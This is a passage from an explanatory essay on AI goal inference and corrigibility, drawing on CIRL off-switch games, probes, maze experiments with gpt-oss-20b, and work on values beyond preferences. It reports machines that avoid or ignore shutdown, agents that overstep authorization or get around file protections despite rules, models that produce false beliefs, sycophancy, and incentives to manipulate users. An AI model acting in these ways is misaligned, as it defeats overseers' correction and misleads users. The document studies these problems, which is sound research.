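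The study used one model from 2023, synthetic training conversations and a small, highly educated group of users. Its four attributes are much simpler than goals. Later work extends it a little. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) condenses a model's information about its user into 128 numbers and reports that researchers can use them to read and rewrite the model's beliefs about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons behind such inferences, such as guessing a user's gender from a liking for heavy weights. The paper calls its dataset relatively contrived and leaves further investigation for later.

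*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes closer to goal inference. Its probe distinguished without error between people who shared something to get recognition and people who shared it to get an evaluation. A classifier given only the words that occurred was right 48% of the time on new phrasings, so the probe must have used more than vocabulary.

But this probe could distinguish only two intentions. Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, so it is limited to a hand-written list of possibilities, much like an inverse planner's goal space. A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. An inverse planner uses every number on its list in the calculation, but with a network, researchers have to test whether the information is used by editing it. The results can be disappointing even when designers built the reports into the network, as Doering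 and colleagues found with beliefs.

### Why an unsure assistant might accept correction

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following Soares and colleagues, defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Designers could try to add corrigibility as a special rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that an assistant can have a reason to defer without such a rule if it is unsure what people want.

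Suppose an assistant's only aim is to do what a person wants, and the person knows more about what they want than the assistant does. If the person tries to stop the assistant, that is evidence that they don't want its next action. Stopping then serves the assistant's aim better than carrying on.

The act-or-ask calculation shows how much this reason is worth. After one step, preparing A was worth 6.4 on average, including the cases in which the assistant prepared the wrong end and lost 20. If the agent can stop the assistant whenever it is about to make this mistake, and doing nothing is worth 0, the average rises to 8.8. In general, with p for the probability of A,

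value of letting the agent intervene = 20 × (1 − p)

The value of letting the agent intervene falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain of the agent's goals. If a certain assistant also thinks people sometimes say "stop" by mistake, it has a reason to ignore them.

### When the true goal is not on the list

An assistant can become almost certain of the wrong goal if it doesn't consider the right one. Suppose it considers only A and B, and the agent has just walked one step past A on its way to C. As before, the assistant is 99.94% sure of A. When it starts to prepare A, the agent calls out "stop". The assistant assumes that people get such calls wrong 1% of the time, so by Bayes' rule its confidence in A drops only to about 94%. It still expects preparing A to be worth about 8.3, so it carries on and loses 20.

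If the assistant treats the two calls as independent evidence, a second "stop" would make it give up on A, but it would then favour B, which is also wrong. Adding the hypothesis "some other goal" works much better here. The assistant is then 96% sure of A before the first call and only about 20% sure after it, so it stops.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a game in which no amount of instruction helps. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled their argument. At each turn, a human recommends an action and a machine decides whether to take it. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 if a quantity θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true.

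One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function. It computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ, so it gets 2 or 54 but never −50. Both values are higher than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and would do so even if it had the exact value of θ. The machine is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 to the human's average result. The human can never win more than 2 in a game, so the average is negative.

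Carey then added an off switch in several forms.

| Version of the game | What a faulty machine does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The program forces the machine to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but able to avoid the switch | Avoids it | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working machine | 0 |
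| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids it | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in whether the machine loses or gains a trivial amount by avoiding the switch, so a designer could hardly rely on that solution.

The original argument still holds if the machine has the correct probabilities, but Carey's game shows how heavily it depends on that assumption. A designer would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey considers Bayesian reasoning over all possible values intractable. The sign error is an extreme case, and the game doesn't show how often real systems would contain anything like it. But an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so an argument that works only when the rest of the design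 is correct is of limited use. Carey would rather have a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works. The third row of the table shows that this isn't enough either if the machine can avoid the switch.

Even with the right goals on the assistant's list, a person may be unable to correct the assistant simply by acting well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is among the best for two goals, the assistant can remain uncertain about the true goal after observing that action, however reliable the person is. For example, suppose two goals are equally likely, and the true goal has one best action, while the other goal has that action and one more. A perfectly reliable person who takes the shared action raises the probability of the true goal from 50% to only 67%. To correct the assistant, the person would have to choose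 actions partly for what they communicate, and the assistant would have to expect this.

A trained network has no written list of goals, but it can still lack a concept. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves to score well on a narrow measure. Such a system might discard whatever it uses to represent consent or deception, because these representations seem unnecessary for its score. It would then treat corrections that involve consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet validated on deployed systems. If this happened, it would be harder to notice than a goal missing from an inverse planner's list.

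Trained systems can also learn to defer, as AssistanceZero did when players corrected what it built. The argument about uncertainty therefore applies to any system, hand-written or trained, that assigns roughly the right probabilities to roughly the right possibilities and acts on them.

### Aims that no list contains

Carey's requirement is especially hard to meet because people's aims vary so much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method for guessing half-spelled words could handle hundreds of goals, but the programmer could describe all of them in the same way. Goals like making a dinner feel relaxed or being fair to a colleague are hard to describe in a planning language at all. A language model is trained on many examples of people applying words like "relaxed" and "fair".

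*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes both the usual explicit models and the usual training methods for treating human values as preferences that a single scale can represent. It gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may reasonably consider neither option better, without considering them equally good. An observer that infers one number for each option can't represent this.

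The usual reward functions also add up a value for each moment, so they can't represent the desire to keep a promise unless the description of each moment includes the promise. Preferences change as people learn and reflect, and they depend on the situation and on other people. Some changes come from manipulation, addiction or oppressive circumstances, so an assistant can't simply serve a person's current preferences.

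Tan and colleagues think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they suggest modelling this in three stages. The woman with the four plates, for example, might be deciding between her best plates and her everyday ones. First, she evaluates each set by separate standards, such as beauty and the risk of breakage. Next, she weighs these standards against each other, if she can. Beauty may count for more at an anniversary dinner, and breakage at a children's party. Finally, she decides. An observer with this model could predict that she will use the everyday plates for the children even if it has only seen her choose the best ones.

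A language model could supply the meanings of words like "beautiful" or "helpful", which Tan and colleagues admit would be hard to learn from decisions alone. But they expect language models to be poor models of humans on their own, because these models have trouble combining concepts reliably. They would therefore put the language model's knowledge inside an explicit model of how people evaluate and decide. They want that model to assume, as SIPS does, that people use limited time and memory sensibly. This assumption may avoid the problem that behaviour alone can't identify a person's goals, but only by ruling out perverse agents.

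Their evidence about language models is from 2024 or earlier, so the claim about reliability needs updating. AutoToM's explicit calculation still improved newer models, but it added much less to GPT-5.2 than to GPT-4o. Better models would do less to weaken the case for keeping incommensurable values separate, because that case depends on what people's values are like.

Tan and colleagues would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, whose details society should agree on, rather than with its user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to the person while making sure they are well informed. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. One way to build it is to train a network on human judgments about good assistance, so the network would learn much of this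 standard. The explicit model of the user would provide calibrated estimates of the user's goals. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their structured components may prove unnecessary.

### Knowing a goal without sharing it

A system that can infer what people want still needs something else to make it act on their behalf. A burglar, for example, can work out when a family will be away as well as a helpful neighbour can.

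In CLIPS, a separate, readable part of the program chooses actions that lower the expected cost of reaching the person's goal. An engineer can check this part, and can also see that reversing only the sign of that cost would let an opponent use the same inferences to get in the person's way.

A trained network has no such line of code, so researchers have to test whether it acts on the information it contains. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The researchers estimated from its activations where it "believed" it was, and from its moves how much it valued each square. They then measured

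gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

where both values depend on the estimated belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. Meanwhile, the probes became worse at locating it. On unfamiliar states, they placed it within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The smaller gap therefore can't come simply from a more precise picture of the maze.

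The gap is a rough measure, because some of it may reflect poor estimates of what the model valued. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way but still tried to walk into it. These cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

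Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decisions. They added a sentence to its reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct. This switched its preferred move every time its confidence was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%. Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations in a stretch of 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases.

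The dashboard's edits succeeded far more often, so activation edits don't always fail. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also reports some success with the model's own goals. It identifies attention heads (components that retrieve information from earlier text) that repeatedly use the task description to select the next step. Changing what these heads retrieve can redirect what the model writes. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might have worked, and that their measurements don't identify why any particular edit failed.

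Their maze involves a task from the prompt, while an assistant has to act on what a person wants. *They Infer What You Meant* studies a case closer to the assistant's. Its probe always identified the senders who wanted recognition, but the models' replies matched that wish only about 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The failure appeared in three of six models, and the paper suggests that those three may have a stronger habit of giving feedback. If so, the person's intention was available inside the network, but training had led it to respond differently.

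### Misunderstanding or disregard?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system lacks a goal or lacks the ability to pursue it. A system with harmful goals could also behave well whenever that served those goals. In the paper's maze experiments, gpt-oss-20b always fetched the key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The model may only have learned that keys in mazes are usually useful, though an observer might conclude that getting the key was its goal.

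Similarly, a report that a model exceeded its authorization does not by itself show whether the model misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.

Stating the limit more clearly partly tests whether a model oversteps because it misjudges what people want. Claude Code stopped overstepping in Qu and colleagues' scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, which suggests that it had misjudged what people would permit. Kimi K3 sometimes got around a file's protection despite an explicit rule, so misjudging an unstated wish can't explain those cases. But the model may have lost track of the rule during a long session, and the test can't show whether it did or whether it disregarded the rule. Better goal inference would help when a model misjudges what people would permit, but might not help when it breaks an explicit rule.

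In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, Hewson (2024) warns that a system with theory of mind but the wrong motives could use it against people. He proposes giving AI an objective he calls kindness, which is to maximize the expected rewards of everyone it knows of, now and in the future. This addresses the motive directly, but the system would still have to estimate those rewards. Hewson suggests that it assume people's rewards and ways of acting resemble its own, which is a large assumption for a machine to make. His objective also adds everyone's rewards together, and Tan and colleagues doubt that values are comparable enough for this.

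### Better inference also helps manipulation

A system that can predict what someone will do under each possible belief can also search for a false belief that would make them act in a way that serves the system's goal. An inverse planner can run this search explicitly, and a network can learn to do something similar. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 outperformed people at producing false beliefs when instructed to.

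An assistant can influence its user in harmful ways without intending to deceive them. Tan and colleagues describe an assistant that earns rewards for completing whatever its user currently asks for, and adds these rewards up over time. This assistant would have an incentive to persuade the user to ask for easier things. One possible remedy is to design the assistant to have no preference between different series of requests, but Tan and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

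Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also depends partly on how accurately a model infers the user's views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether two models shifted their answers towards users' political views when they had access to earlier conversations. Access alone made no significant difference. But sycophancy was between a quarter and half a point higher on the rating scale when the conversations let a model infer the user's views very accurately than when it could not infer them. This is an association in only two models, but it is what we would expect if a model used its inferences to please the user. In that case, more accurate inferences would increase sycophancy unless training also changed how the model used them.
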